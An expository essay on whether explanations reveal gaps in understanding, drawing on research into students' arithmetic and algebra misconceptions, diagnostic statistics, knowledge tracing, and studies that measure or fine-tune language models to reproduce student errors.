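# Using a Model's Own Explanations to Find Gaps in Its Understanding

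## Judging understanding from explanations

Teachers ask students to explain their work because a wrong explanation often shows which idea the student has misunderstood. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also explain concepts, solutions and their own answers. Whether these explanations reliably show what a model has misunderstood is a question for AI research, but much of the groundwork for answering it comes from studies of schoolchildren.

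A solver has to find x in 3(x + 4) = 18. The 3 multiplies everything in the bracket, so the next line should be 3x + 12 = 18, which gives x = 2. The solver multiplies only the first term, writes 3x + 4 = 18 and gets x = 14/3. A teacher asks how to multiply out a bracket, and the solver replies that the number outside multiplies the first term inside. The reply matches the working, so the teacher knows what to correct.

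The solver might instead correctly reply that the number outside the brackets multiplies every term inside, despite having just failed to apply that rule. A different solver might get x = 2 and then state the wrong rule. That solver may never have used the rule, since dividing both sides by 3 gives x + 4 = 6 without multiplying out. But a wrong rule can also give right answers. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, describes pupils who compare decimals as if they were whole numbers, so they think 0.532 is larger than 0.62 because 532 is larger than 62. These pupils are always right when the two decimals have the same number of decimal places, and neither they nor their teachers notice the fault.

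Physics students also reach correct answers through wrong reasoning. One question in a widely used mechanics test has a car pushing a truck at constant speed and asks how the forces between them compare. They are equal because any two bodies push on each other equally. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) reports that some students choose "equal" because they think the constant speed makes the two forces balance. In one earlier set of interviews, eight out of ten correct answers to the question came from applying the wrong law of motion.

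A *gap* is any part of a concept that is missing, wrong or unstable in a person's or model's understanding. A *misconception* is a stable wrong idea or rule that produces the same kind of error across many problems. A *slip* is a one-off error by someone who has the right idea. Olivier points out that experts also make slips and correct them without help. The line 3x + 4 = 18 could come from either a misconception or a slip. Multiplying only the first term is a common misconception, and *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (Sonkar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a catalogue of "mal-rules", which are misconceptions in the form of exact wrong procedures. But a careless solver who knows the right rule could write the same line once.

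### Language models and three kinds of explanation

A language model is a neural network, a layered system of simple computing units, which developers train on very large amounts of text until it is good at predicting how a text continues. Training adjusts the *weights*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between units. The weights then stay the same in ordinary use. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which can give a model a new skill or, with the wrong examples, a new error. Sonkar and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned models on faulty algebra until they reproduced students' mistakes. *Activations* are the numbers the units compute while the model processes a particular text, so they change with every input.

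People use "explanation" for three kinds of text that a model can write. A *subject explanation* explains a concept or method in general, as a textbook does: "to expand a bracket, multiply every term inside by the number outside." A model can write that sentence without solving any equation. *Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the steps a model writes before its answer, here the lines from 3(x + 4) = 18 to a value of x. An *account of an answer* is what the model says about why it gave that answer, for instance that it multiplied out the bracket and then subtracted 4 from both sides. Machine-learning papers usually call this last kind a "self-explanation", but in education research that word means explaining material to oneself while studying it.

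The distinction matters because what a model writes on the way to its answer can influence that answer, while an account written afterwards cannot. A model that writes 3x + 4 = 18 as part of its working has that line in front of it when it writes the next one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on accounts written afterwards, endorses the argument that a model generates them by the same process as the answer, with no further information about how that process went. Such an account may still be right, because a model could reread its working and guess the rule behind 3x + 4 = 18, as a teacher can. But the account could equally be a story that only sounds reasonable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it merely sounds reasonable to people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision.

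### From a faulty explanation to a gap

For a faulty explanation to lead a reader to a gap, four conditions have to hold:

1. The fault is stable enough to find.
2. The fault shows in the explanation.
3. A reader can identify it there.
4. The resulting diagnosis predicts new errors.

Students' misconceptions meet the condition of stability fairly well. Olivier explains that students form most of their wrong rules by applying a right one to problems it doesn't fit, as when they extend whole-number rules to decimals. The rule still works for part of the curriculum, so students keep using it. Olivier quotes Léonard and Sackur-Grisvard: "A conception that fails all the time cannot persist." Most language models, however, generate words partly at random, so the same question can produce 3x + 12 on one run and 3x + 4 on the next. One faulty explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence of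 a misconception, though it may still indicate an unstable grasp of the rule, which counts as a gap.

A stable fault may still not show up in the explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes a correct algorithm but makes errors when it tries to follow it, often while updating the variables from one step to the next. The errors disappear when a Python interpreter runs the algorithm instead, so the algorithm itself is sound and a reader would not find the cause of the errors in it.

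Even when a fault is visible, the reader can misidentify it. Olivier gives the example of young pupils who find 523 + 25 harder than 593 + 25, although only the second sum needs carrying. They often answer the first with 748 or 48. Clinical research suggests that these pupils believe addition always takes two numbers. The 5 in the hundreds column has nothing below it, so they either add a digit from another column to it or leave it out. Writing 025 under 523 would address this belief. A teacher might instead conclude that the pupils do not understand place value or do not know how to carry, but reteaching place value would not address the problem. An explanation such as "I added up the columns" would fit all of these diagnoses, so the reader would have to know the possible diagnoses in advance to ask a question that distinguishes them.

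We can test a diagnosis by checking whether it predicts the solver's answers to new problems. If the solver believes that the number outside the brackets multiplies only the first term, they should turn 5(x + 2) = 30 into 5x + 2 = 30 and get x = 28/5 instead of 4. A solver whose earlier mistake was just a slip will probably get 4. The diagnosis also predicts which problems the solver will get right, since the faulty rule doesn't affect equations without brackets. By Sonkar and colleagues' definition, a realistic simulated student must reproduce the misconception at least 90% of the time on the types of problem where it applies and solve at least 90% of the others correctly. To expose a misconception, a new problem must be one where the misconception leads to a wrong answer. A pupil who treats decimals as whole numbers will correctly say that 0.62 is larger than 0.4, but will also say that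 0.32 is larger than 0.4.

### From a sound explanation to no gap

Concluding that a solver has no gap because its explanation is sound is a much stronger claim than concluding that it has a gap because its explanation is faulty. One fault in the explanation is enough to point to a gap, but a sound explanation rules out gaps only if every gap the solver might have had would have produced a fault in it. Examiners rely on the stronger inference whenever they give credit for a good definition.

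In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define understanding a subject by performance on questions drawn at random from it. The average score must reach a pass mark, and the probability of a ridiculous answer, one that scores zero, must stay below a very small limit. In their example the limit is 0.00052, or about one answer in 2,000. Checking that limit by questions alone is slow. An agent that answers 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate as high as 0.003. After 10,000 such answers the upper bound falls to 0.0003, which is below the limit, but an exam of that length is impractical for a school.

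An explanation shortens the test when it gives a general procedure, because the procedure covers many questions the examiner hasn't asked. Suppose the agent states its procedure for multiplication, and multiplication makes up a share p of the subject. The examiner can score that share by inspecting the procedure and draw questions only from the rest. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that an examiner without the explanation would need between 1/(1 − p) and 1/(1 − p)² times as many questions for the same gain in precision. If p is one half, that is two to four times as many.

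The saving depends on two assumptions, which they state: the agent used the procedure it gave, and it would apply that procedure reliably to every question the procedure covers. They also want the procedure written unambiguously, for example as an equation or code. The solver who recites the right rule for brackets but writes 3x + 4 violates at least one of the assumptions, and you couldn't tell this from the recitation alone.

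With people, there is some further support for inferring understanding from a good explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people could in theory misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few predictable ones. A short exam can therefore test for most of the likely misunderstandings, and an examiner can reasonably expect a person who can say what a haiku is to recognise one too. Expecting the same of a language model assumes that models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do, which requires separate evidence.

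### Explanation as a diagnostic test

Both inferences can hold to a degree, and medicine has standard measures for this. Here, a faulty explanation is a positive test result, and a gap in understanding is the condition being tested for. *Sensitivity* is the proportion of solvers with the gap whose explanations are faulty. *Specificity* is the proportion of solvers without the gap whose explanations are sound. The following table uses invented numbers.

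| Invented numbers | Gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty explanation | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Sound explanation | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is 30/50, or 60%, and specificity is 135/150, or 90%. The 20 solvers in the lower left recite the right rule but still have the gap. The 15 in the upper right understand the concept but explain it badly.

A reader with one explanation wants to know how likely it is that the solver has a gap, given that explanation. Of the 45 faulty explanations, 30 come from solvers with a gap, so the positive predictive value is 67% (the term is used in Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*). Of the 155 sound explanations, 135 come from solvers without a gap, so the negative predictive value is 87%. This is only 12 percentage points higher than the share of all solvers who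 had no gap, which was 75%.

Predictive values also depend on how common the condition is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If only 10 of the 200 solvers had the gap, 25 explanations would be faulty, but only 6 of those would come from solvers with the gap. If 150 had it, 95% of the faulty explanations would come from solvers with the gap, but fewer than half of the sound ones would come from solvers who understood. A test's negative results can also be much more reliable than its positive ones, or the reverse. Monaghan and colleagues describe a blood measure for prostate cancer with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Its negative results were correct in 96% of cases and its positive results in 26%.

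To fill in such a table for real solvers, a researcher needs an independent way to tell who has the gap. Yasuda and colleagues added subquestions to the mechanics test, each on one idea that a question required. They counted a correct answer as genuine only if the student also got the subquestions right. (They call the other correct answers "false positives" because a positive result in their study means understanding. In a test for gaps, these are false negatives.) Among more than 1,100 Japanese university students, correct answers that failed this check on only four of the thirty questions made up about 10% of a middling student's total score.

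There are two main alternatives to reading a language model's explanations. One is behavioural testing, which judges understanding only from the model's answers to chosen questions or tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fast, cheap and easy to apply on a large scale. But two models can give identical answers even if one uses a general method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar questions.

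Researchers can instead look inside the model by training a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a property such as "this statement is true" from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

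## Misconceptions in students and in language models

In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who were building teaching software at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, concluded from experience that students follow procedures very well, but often the wrong ones. Teachers often put the resulting wrong answers down to carelessness. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191 instead of 4803. Working from the right, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17 and 3 for 2 + 1.

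That sum came from a word problem, which the boy had correctly turned into an addition on scratch paper. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

### Errors that follow rules

Brown and Burton's program BUGGY (1978) represents a skill such as subtraction as a network of small steps. A *bug* is a small change to one of the steps, and the changed network gives the answers that a student with that fault would give. Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, which searches test papers for bugs automatically. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) require a diagnosed bug to reproduce a student's answers to an entire test, including the digits of the wrong ones, a standard that random errors would hardly ever meet. VanLehn (1987) reports in *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* that researchers using DEBUGGY found 76 different subtraction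 bugs in the work of thousands of students. Similar studies found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

Derek Sleeman catalogued similar errors in algebra in the 1980s, and Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb's 1990 study of *mal-rules* gave later researchers a standard list. Because a mal-rule is as exact as a correct rule, anyone can work out the answers it gives. The table below shows the answers to 3(x + 4) = 18 under four mal-rules from the catalogue in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*.

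| What the solver does | Line in the working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solves it correctly | 3x + 12 = 18 | x = 2 |
| Multiplies only the first term | 3x + 4 = 18 | x = 14/3 |
| Multiplies only the last term | x + 12 = 18 | x = 6 |
| Adds the 3 instead of multiplying | 3 + x + 4 = 18 | x = 11 |
| Expands correctly, then doesn't divide the right side by 3 | 3x = 6 | x = 6 |

Only one of these four mal-rules gives 14/3 and only one gives 11, so a teacher who sees either answer knows which rule to correct. But multiplying only the last term and forgetting to divide both give 6, so the teacher can't tell which rule produced that answer. More equations of the form a(x + c) = d wouldn't help, because both rules always give x = d − ac. The teacher would need an equation with a number in front of the x, such as 3(2x + 4) = 18, where the right answer is x = 1, multiplying only the last term gives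 3, and forgetting to divide gives 6. Alternatively, the teacher could look at the working for the original equation, since a solver who multiplies only the last term writes x + 12 = 18 and one who forgets to divide writes 3x = 6.

A bug can also produce right answers. Some pupils subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, even when the smaller one is on top. This gives 26 for 52 − 38 (the right answer is 14), but it also gives 26 for 58 − 32, which is correct. The answer is wrong only when a column needs borrowing. If the last digits are random, the top one is at least as large as the bottom one in 55 of the 100 possible pairs. A pupil with this bug would therefore get 55% of two-digit subtractions right, provided the first number always has the larger tens digit. On three-digit problems of the same kind, where two columns might need borrowing, the pupil would get about 30%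 right. A teacher might not notice the bug at all from a worksheet with little borrowing.

### How stable students' errors are

Brown and VanLehn explained many bugs as improvised repairs. A student who has never learned a step, or has forgotten it, gets stuck when a problem requires it. During a test there is nobody to ask, so the student improvises a way to continue.

VanLehn traces one subtraction bug back to textbooks. All the textbooks in his sample introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19. In these problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, so the examples fit two rules. A pupil who meets 365 − 109 has to choose between them. Borrowing from the 6 gives the correct 256, and borrowing from the 3 gives 166. A pupil who reduces neither digit gets 266.

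The same pupil may make different choices on different problems. VanLehn reproduces a test in which one pupil skipped the step on three problems, borrowed from the correct column on two and from the leftmost column on seven. He calls this *bug migration*. In his account, the pupil lacks a rule for where to borrow throughout the test, and only the repair changes. The two correct borrowings were lucky repairs, so they don't show that the pupil knew the rule. A gap in knowledge can therefore persist while the errors it causes change. This matters for language models because their answers also vary between attempts.

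Such shifting errors may partly explain why the diagnostic programs failed to diagnose many students. According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992), BUGGY and two similar systems could not diagnose about 50% of children. Some of these children may have made slips or switched between repairs, and others may have had bugs that nobody had catalogued. The system described in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) partly addresses the problem of uncatalogued bugs. It uses a student's answers to work out how the student might be combining basic skills wrongly, rather than matching the answers against a list written by hand.

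### Rules or fragments

Andrea diSessa, who studied how people learn physics, doubted that beginners' ideas are as orderly as a list of bugs suggests. In his view, beginners have many small, loosely connected intuitions, and each question brings some of them to mind. Suppose a student says that summers are hot because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. The student may hold a wrong theory of the seasons, or may never have thought about the seasons before and be drawing on the intuition that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. That intuition is right for fires and lamps, so teaching the student to reject it altogether would be a mistake.

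The two views predict different results when a teacher rewords a question. A student with a wrong rule should make the same error again, as the boy with the carrying bug did when his sum came from a word problem. A student with fragments might give a different explanation each time, because the new wording brings different intuitions to mind. One wrong explanation would then show what the student thought of on that occasion, but it wouldn't predict much about the student's other answers.

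Both views could be right in different subjects. VanLehn chose arithmetic partly because most pupils treat its procedures as arbitrary manipulation of symbols, so everyday intuitions are unlikely to interfere. Physics students, by contrast, have years of experience pushing and dropping things. *A Framework for Cognitive Diagnosis*, a paper on computer models of students' errors, makes a related distinction between bugs in a procedure and misconceptions, which it proposes to treat as violations of a subject's principles. On this view, a pupil could have a bug in subtraction without any wrong belief about numbers.

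### Asking for reasons as well as answers

In a *clinical interview*, a researcher watches a student solve a problem aloud, then asks follow-up questions chosen to distinguish between the remaining possible explanations of the student's reasoning. This is probably the most informative of the methods, but it takes an expert's time for every student, and the questions can give the student new ideas.

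A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test that adapts part of the interview for a whole class. Each wrong option matches a known misconception, so a wrong choice is informative in the same way as x = 14/3. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, the mechanics test with the car and the truck, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. A right choice is less informative because students don't explain their answers.

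*Two-tier tests*, which the science educator David Treagust developed in the 1980s, ask for an answer and then for the reason behind it. The wrong options in the second tier usually come from what students have said in interviews or written in their own words. A student passes an item only by getting both tiers right.

Guessing makes the results harder to interpret. With four answers and four reasons, a student who guesses both will pair the right answer with a wrong reason on 3/16 of the items, or about 19%, without having any misconception. They will get both tiers right on only 1/16, or about 6%. The second tier is therefore better at removing credit for lucky answers than at proving that a student believes a particular wrong reason. Students also only have to recognise a good reason, which can be easier than writing one.

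Right answers given for wrong reasons made up eight in ten correct answers to the car-and-truck question, but about a tenth of a middling student's score in Yasuda and colleagues' survey. The first figure comes from a handful of interviews about a question notorious for this problem, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for tests in general. Even the lower figure is large enough to hide a misconception in an individual student. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues studied wrong rules in signed-number arithmetic in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, and expected test scoring to become much more valid if it took students' misconceptions into account.

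### How much the working adds

With language models, researchers can now measure how much a student's written steps help with a diagnosis, because they can give the same reader the same wrong answer with and without the steps. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 mal-rules from 67 education papers into short programs and provides 498 templates for problems that trigger them. It then uses language models as the readers. In one example, a student works out √(x² + 25) for x = 8 and gets 13, apparently by taking the root of each term and adding. The model has to predict the same student's answer to a question about the straight-line distance from the start after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The mal-rule gives 11, while the correct distance is about 8.5.

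Nine models solved 66% of the problems correctly but predicted the student's next error only 40% of the time when the new problem took a different form. Seeing the student's steps as well as the answer improved the predictions by 3 to 15 percentage points. The steps therefore contained information that the answer lacked, but models that saw both were still often wrong.

The models had trouble applying mal-rules as well as identifying them. When Chen and colleagues described the misconception in words to three of the larger models and asked them to apply it, the models were right 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than when they had to infer the mal-rule from an example (49.3%). A correct description of the misconception is evidently not enough for a model to work out what the student will do.

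More than one line of reasoning can also lead to the same wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 word problems, each with a wrong answer, and had it write twelve pieces of faulty reasoning that led to that answer. They kept a piece only if a second model judged it realistic and a third model, shown all but its last line, reached the same wrong answer. Of the 1,848 questions with any reasoning left, 52.6% had at least two different misconceptions behind the same answer. Language models generated both the reasoning and the tutoring data it started from, so the figure describes possible lines of reasoning, and real pupils may use fewer of them.

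During filtering, the second model gave 67.3% of the reasoning the top mark for realism, but only 42.9% of it led the third model back to the wrong answer. Many of these explanations would convince a teacher but are not enough to reproduce the error.

### Whether models err as students do

By Brown and VanLehn's standard for students, a model would have a misconception if one wrong rule reproduced its answers across a whole set of problems. A weaker test is whether models tend toward the same wrong answers as students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) applied this test to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It used 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension, each answered by at least 50 students.

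When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, the probabilities they gave to the wrong options correlated moderately with how often students chose them, at 0.28 to 0.37 for the models reported in detail. When a model answered incorrectly, it picked the wrong option students chose most often 49% to 59% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks among the three wrong options. Model size made little difference to this match rate. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and the largest made 435, but 52% and 59% of those errors, respectively, matched the students' most common wrong choice.

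The researchers also scored the models by the probability each one assigned to the text of an option when it followed the question alone. The match with students' most common errors dropped to between 39% and 44%, and the largest Qwen model's errors rose from 435 to 1,323. If the original errors came from firmly held wrong ideas, we would expect them to persist under a different scoring method. But the second method is crude, since a model can assign a sentence a low probability because of its wording, so the drop isn't strong evidence against misconceptions either.

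The larger limitation is that each question is independent of the others. A model might choose the wrong option that students choose most often because it has the same wrong idea, or because that option looks most like a right answer. To tell these two causes apart, a researcher would need several questions on which the wrong idea predicts a particular error, as DEBUGGY had for subtraction.

### Errors that arise in training

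Such sets of questions exist for grammar. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model from scratch on 100 million words and saved copies of it during training. They tested the copies on 67 categories of English grammar, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in a pair are nearly the same, but one breaks a grammatical rule. A model that has learned the rule should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

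In 34 categories, the model favoured the grammatical sentences, on average, both early and late in training. In 9, it began with the wrong preference and later corrected it. In the remaining 24, it had the wrong preference early and still had it when averaged over the last 30% of the saved copies, although the preference in one of these categories was correct by the very end. No category went from right to wrong. Most of the lasting preferences, right or wrong, seem to have formed by about step 7,000 of 30,800.

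Manna and colleagues suspect that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other and then has trouble overcoming this. "Patrick is irritating to talk to" is grammatical, unlike "Patrick is about to talk to". But in a large collection of American texts, "about" follows words like "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, so a learner that used only neighbouring words would prefer the ungrammatical sentence. To prefer the grammatical one, the model has to connect "irritating" with the missing object after "talk to".

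This resembles the problem VanLehn described with textbooks, where pupils who had seen only two-column subtractions could borrow from the leftmost column and be right every time. Predicting a word from its neighbour also works often enough for a language model to learn it, and the sentences where it fails are rarer.

The explanation still needs a proper test. Manna and colleagues went through the categories by hand and set aside those with badly matched sentences or only slight preferences. They judged that word pairs accounted for 12 of the 14 lasting errors that remained and all 30 lasting successes, but they had not yet built a word-pair model to check these judgements. A larger model with more training might also overcome the errors.

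Even so, these errors persisted across thousands of training steps and appear in averages over many sentences, so they can't be slips. They are closer to misconceptions than anything in the multiple-choice comparison, though an average preference is a looser pattern than a bug that predicts every digit. The study found the errors purely from the model's behaviour, without asking it to explain its grammar.

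### Misconceptions that researchers install

When an error arises in training, researchers have to work out the wrong rule behind it, and they may get it wrong. They can avoid this by installing the error themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues designed MalAlgoLib, a library of algebra problems, for this purpose. It covers 16 types of linear equation and 20 misconceptions. It solves an equation by reducing it one step at a time to a simpler type, and each misconception replaces a correct step with a wrong one. It can therefore produce both the correct working for any problem and the working of a student with a chosen misconception.

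The experiments used three small models: an 8-billion-parameter Llama and versions of Phi-4 and Qwen-3 with about 4 billion parameters each. The researchers first trained each model to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly, then trained it on between 100 and 3,200 examples of a single misconception and tested it on 500 problems of each type. They counted the misconception as installed if the model met the two 90% thresholds that Sonkar and colleagues set for a realistic simulated student.

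Given enough examples, the models generally learned the misconception, but they also got worse at equations it shouldn't affect. A student who multiplies only the first term in a bracket can still solve 3x = 6, but these models no longer did so reliably. The researchers describe this as overapplying the mal-rule. That may be right, but they report only how many answers to those equations were correct, not whether the wrong ones followed the mal-rule.

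Adding correct solutions to the training data largely solved this. For some misconceptions, one correct example for every four faulty ones was enough. The models then applied the misconception only where it was relevant and solved the other equations correctly. As with the subtraction textbooks, the learner needs examples that show where a rule stops applying.

Models that trained on ten misconceptions at once didn't need the extra correct examples. The aim was a model that could imitate many different students and still solve every equation correctly when asked to. As the examples of each misconception increased from 100 to 800, accuracy at solving equations rose from 93% to 98%. The researchers guess that seeing many kinds of error helps a model tell right working from wrong. With only 80 examples of each, however, just one of the ten misconceptions reached the 90% mark.

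All of these models were trained on worked solutions. When the researchers removed the steps and left only the wrong final answers, every model reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples it was trained on. For the misconception of multiplying only the last term, the rate was below 1%. One possible reason is that a final answer can fit more than one mal-rule, as x = 6 does in the table above, while the working shows which one was used. Another is that a small model may be unable to solve a multi-step equation without writing out the steps, whether the rule it applies is right or wrong.

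Prompting a model to play a student with a misconception is much less reliable than training a model to do it. Ikram and colleagues gave models the beginning of a faulty solution and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4% of the time. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time.

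Researchers have also trained factual errors, known as implanted beliefs, into models so that they know in advance what a good diagnosis should find. But a method that finds installed errors might miss natural ones. The MalAlgoLib models learned their mal-rules from written working that contained the faulty step, so their own working may well contain it too. The grammar model learned its errors from ordinary sentences, none of which stated a wrong rule for it to repeat.

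## Estimating understanding from answers alone

For decades, teaching software has estimated what students know by tracking which questions they get right, without asking them for explanations. The same approach suits language models because it is easy to ask them thousands of questions. A model's explanations are therefore worth reading only if they reveal something its answers don't.

### Knowledge tracing

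The ACT Programming Tutor, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, taught beginners to write short programs. It contained several hundred programming rules and checked each step a student entered against them. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes how the tutor estimated the probability that the student had learned each rule. The tutor kept setting exercises until that probability was at least 0.95 for every rule in the current part of the course.

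The method treats each rule as either learned or not learned, and it needs four numbers for each rule:

- The *prior* is the probability that the student knows the rule before using it for the first time.
- The *learning rate*, T, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it on each occasion for using it.
- The *slip rate*, S, is the probability that a student who knows the rule makes a mistake anyway.
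- The *guess rate*, G, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the rule gets the step right anyway.

Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, set out the calculation, which applies Bayes' theorem after every step. If L is the current probability that the student knows the rule, a right answer changes it to

L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G)

and a wrong answer changes it to

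L′ = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)).

In both equations, the top is the probability that the student knows the rule and gives this kind of answer. The bottom adds the probability that the student doesn't know the rule and gives the same kind of answer. Because the student may also learn something from the step, the tutor then makes one more adjustment:

new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T.

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the slip rate is 0.1, the guess rate is 0.2 and the student learns nothing while answering. One right answer raises the probability that the student knows the rule to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.95. If the first answer is wrong, the probability falls to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, and the student then needs four right answers in a row to pass 0.95. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 8.

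The estimate depends heavily on the settings. On true-or-false questions, where the guess rate is 0.5, the student would need six right answers instead of two for the estimate to reach 0.95. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate after a wrong first answer would be 0.20 instead of 0.11.

Corbett and Anderson tested the method on 25 students in an introductory programming course. Across 203 steps, the predicted accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the students' actual accuracy. But on a later quiz, students who had needed more exercises during practice did worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The amount of practice they had needed shouldn't have predicted their scores, because every student had practised until the tutor counted all the rules as learned.

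Several things could explain this. The quiz used a different programming environment, and study habits could affect both practice and quiz scores. Corbett and Anderson also suspected that some students had learned rules other than the intended ones. Early exercises used only simple lists, so students could learn to build a list without understanding how one list can contain another. Their rules would work in those exercises but fail in later ones. Corbett and Anderson acknowledged that the tutor could track how well students manipulated symbols but couldn't directly track whether they understood what they were doing.

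### Questions that need several skills

Standard knowledge tracing assigns a single skill to each question. *Cognitive diagnosis models* allow for questions that need several. They start from a *Q-matrix*, a table in which a 1 means that a question requires a skill. Here is one for four equations:

| Equation | Expand a bracket | Subtract from both sides | Divide both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
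| x + 4 = 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3x + 12 = 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3(x + 4) = 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One of the most widely used of these models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a student needs every skill a question requires. A student who has them all answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the question's slip rate. A student who lacks any of them, whether one or all, answers correctly with probability g, the question's guess rate. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) uses a more general version in which having some of the required skills can raise a student's chance of answering correctly.

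Suppose a student gets the first three equations right and the last one wrong. With three skills, there are eight possible profiles. If all eight were equally likely beforehand, and every question has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, there is now a 74% probability that the student can subtract and divide but not expand, and a 9% probability that the student has all three skills and slipped on the last equation.

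The diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the Q-matrix. A student who solves 3(x + 4) = 18 by dividing first never expands the bracket, but would still get credit for that skill under the table above. The equation 3(x + 4) + x = 20 would be a better test, since dividing by 3 doesn't remove the need to deal with the bracket. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) warns that errors in a Q-matrix can lead to wrong diagnoses, and checks its own matrices against students' answers.

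Even a correct Q-matrix may not separate every profile. If the test contained only the last two equations, a student who couldn't subtract and a student who couldn't divide would each probably fail both questions. More answers to the same two equations wouldn't help. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) deals with this problem.

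### What a mastery estimate leaves out

Knowledge tracing and DINA record only whether an answer is right. For 3(x + 4) = 18, the answers 14/3 and 11 come from different mal-rules, but both methods treat them as the same evidence that the student lacks a skill. Ignoring this difference was a deliberate choice in the Carnegie Mellon tutors. Corbett and colleagues explain that the tutors generally reject a wrong step and leave the student to think again, without trying to diagnose the misconception.

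Some tests, such as concept inventories, contain more information than these methods use. *Cognitive diagnostic assessment of EFL learners' listening barriers through incorrect responses* criticises earlier research on foreign-language listening for undervaluing what students' wrong choices reveal.

A misconception can also make the mastery estimate itself wrong. The pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 55% of two-digit subtractions right, and so has about a 30% chance of getting the first two problems right and reaching 0.95 in the example above. The equations assume that this chance is only 4% for a pupil who doesn't know the rule. Raising the guess rate or listing borrowing as a separate skill would help, but somebody would first have to realise that borrowing was the difficulty. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) warns that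 a wrong or overly broad list of skills gives mastery estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

### Recovering the wrong idea

Naiming Liu and colleagues introduced *open-ended knowledge tracing* for programming courses in 2022. It predicts what a student will write, not only whether it will be right. A prediction of 14/3 would help a teacher more than a prediction of "wrong", although the teacher would still have to work out which idea leads to that answer.

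In *ConceptKT*, Kang, Tang and Yen (2026) tried to predict the missing concept directly. They used 4,048 solutions that six students wrote to maths problems. Three experts labelled which of 55 concepts each problem needed and, where a solution contained a conceptual error, which of them the student lacked. The researchers then gave language models a student's earlier solutions, including the working, and a new problem, and asked them to predict whether the student would solve it and, if not, which concepts would be missing.

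The best model predicted whether answers would be right or wrong with 74% accuracy, but always predicting "right" would probably do as well, because 75% of all the solutions were correct. For missing concepts, the best macro-F1 score was 17%, compared with 2% for open-ended knowledge tracing. Macro-F1 penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, and it gives every concept equal weight.

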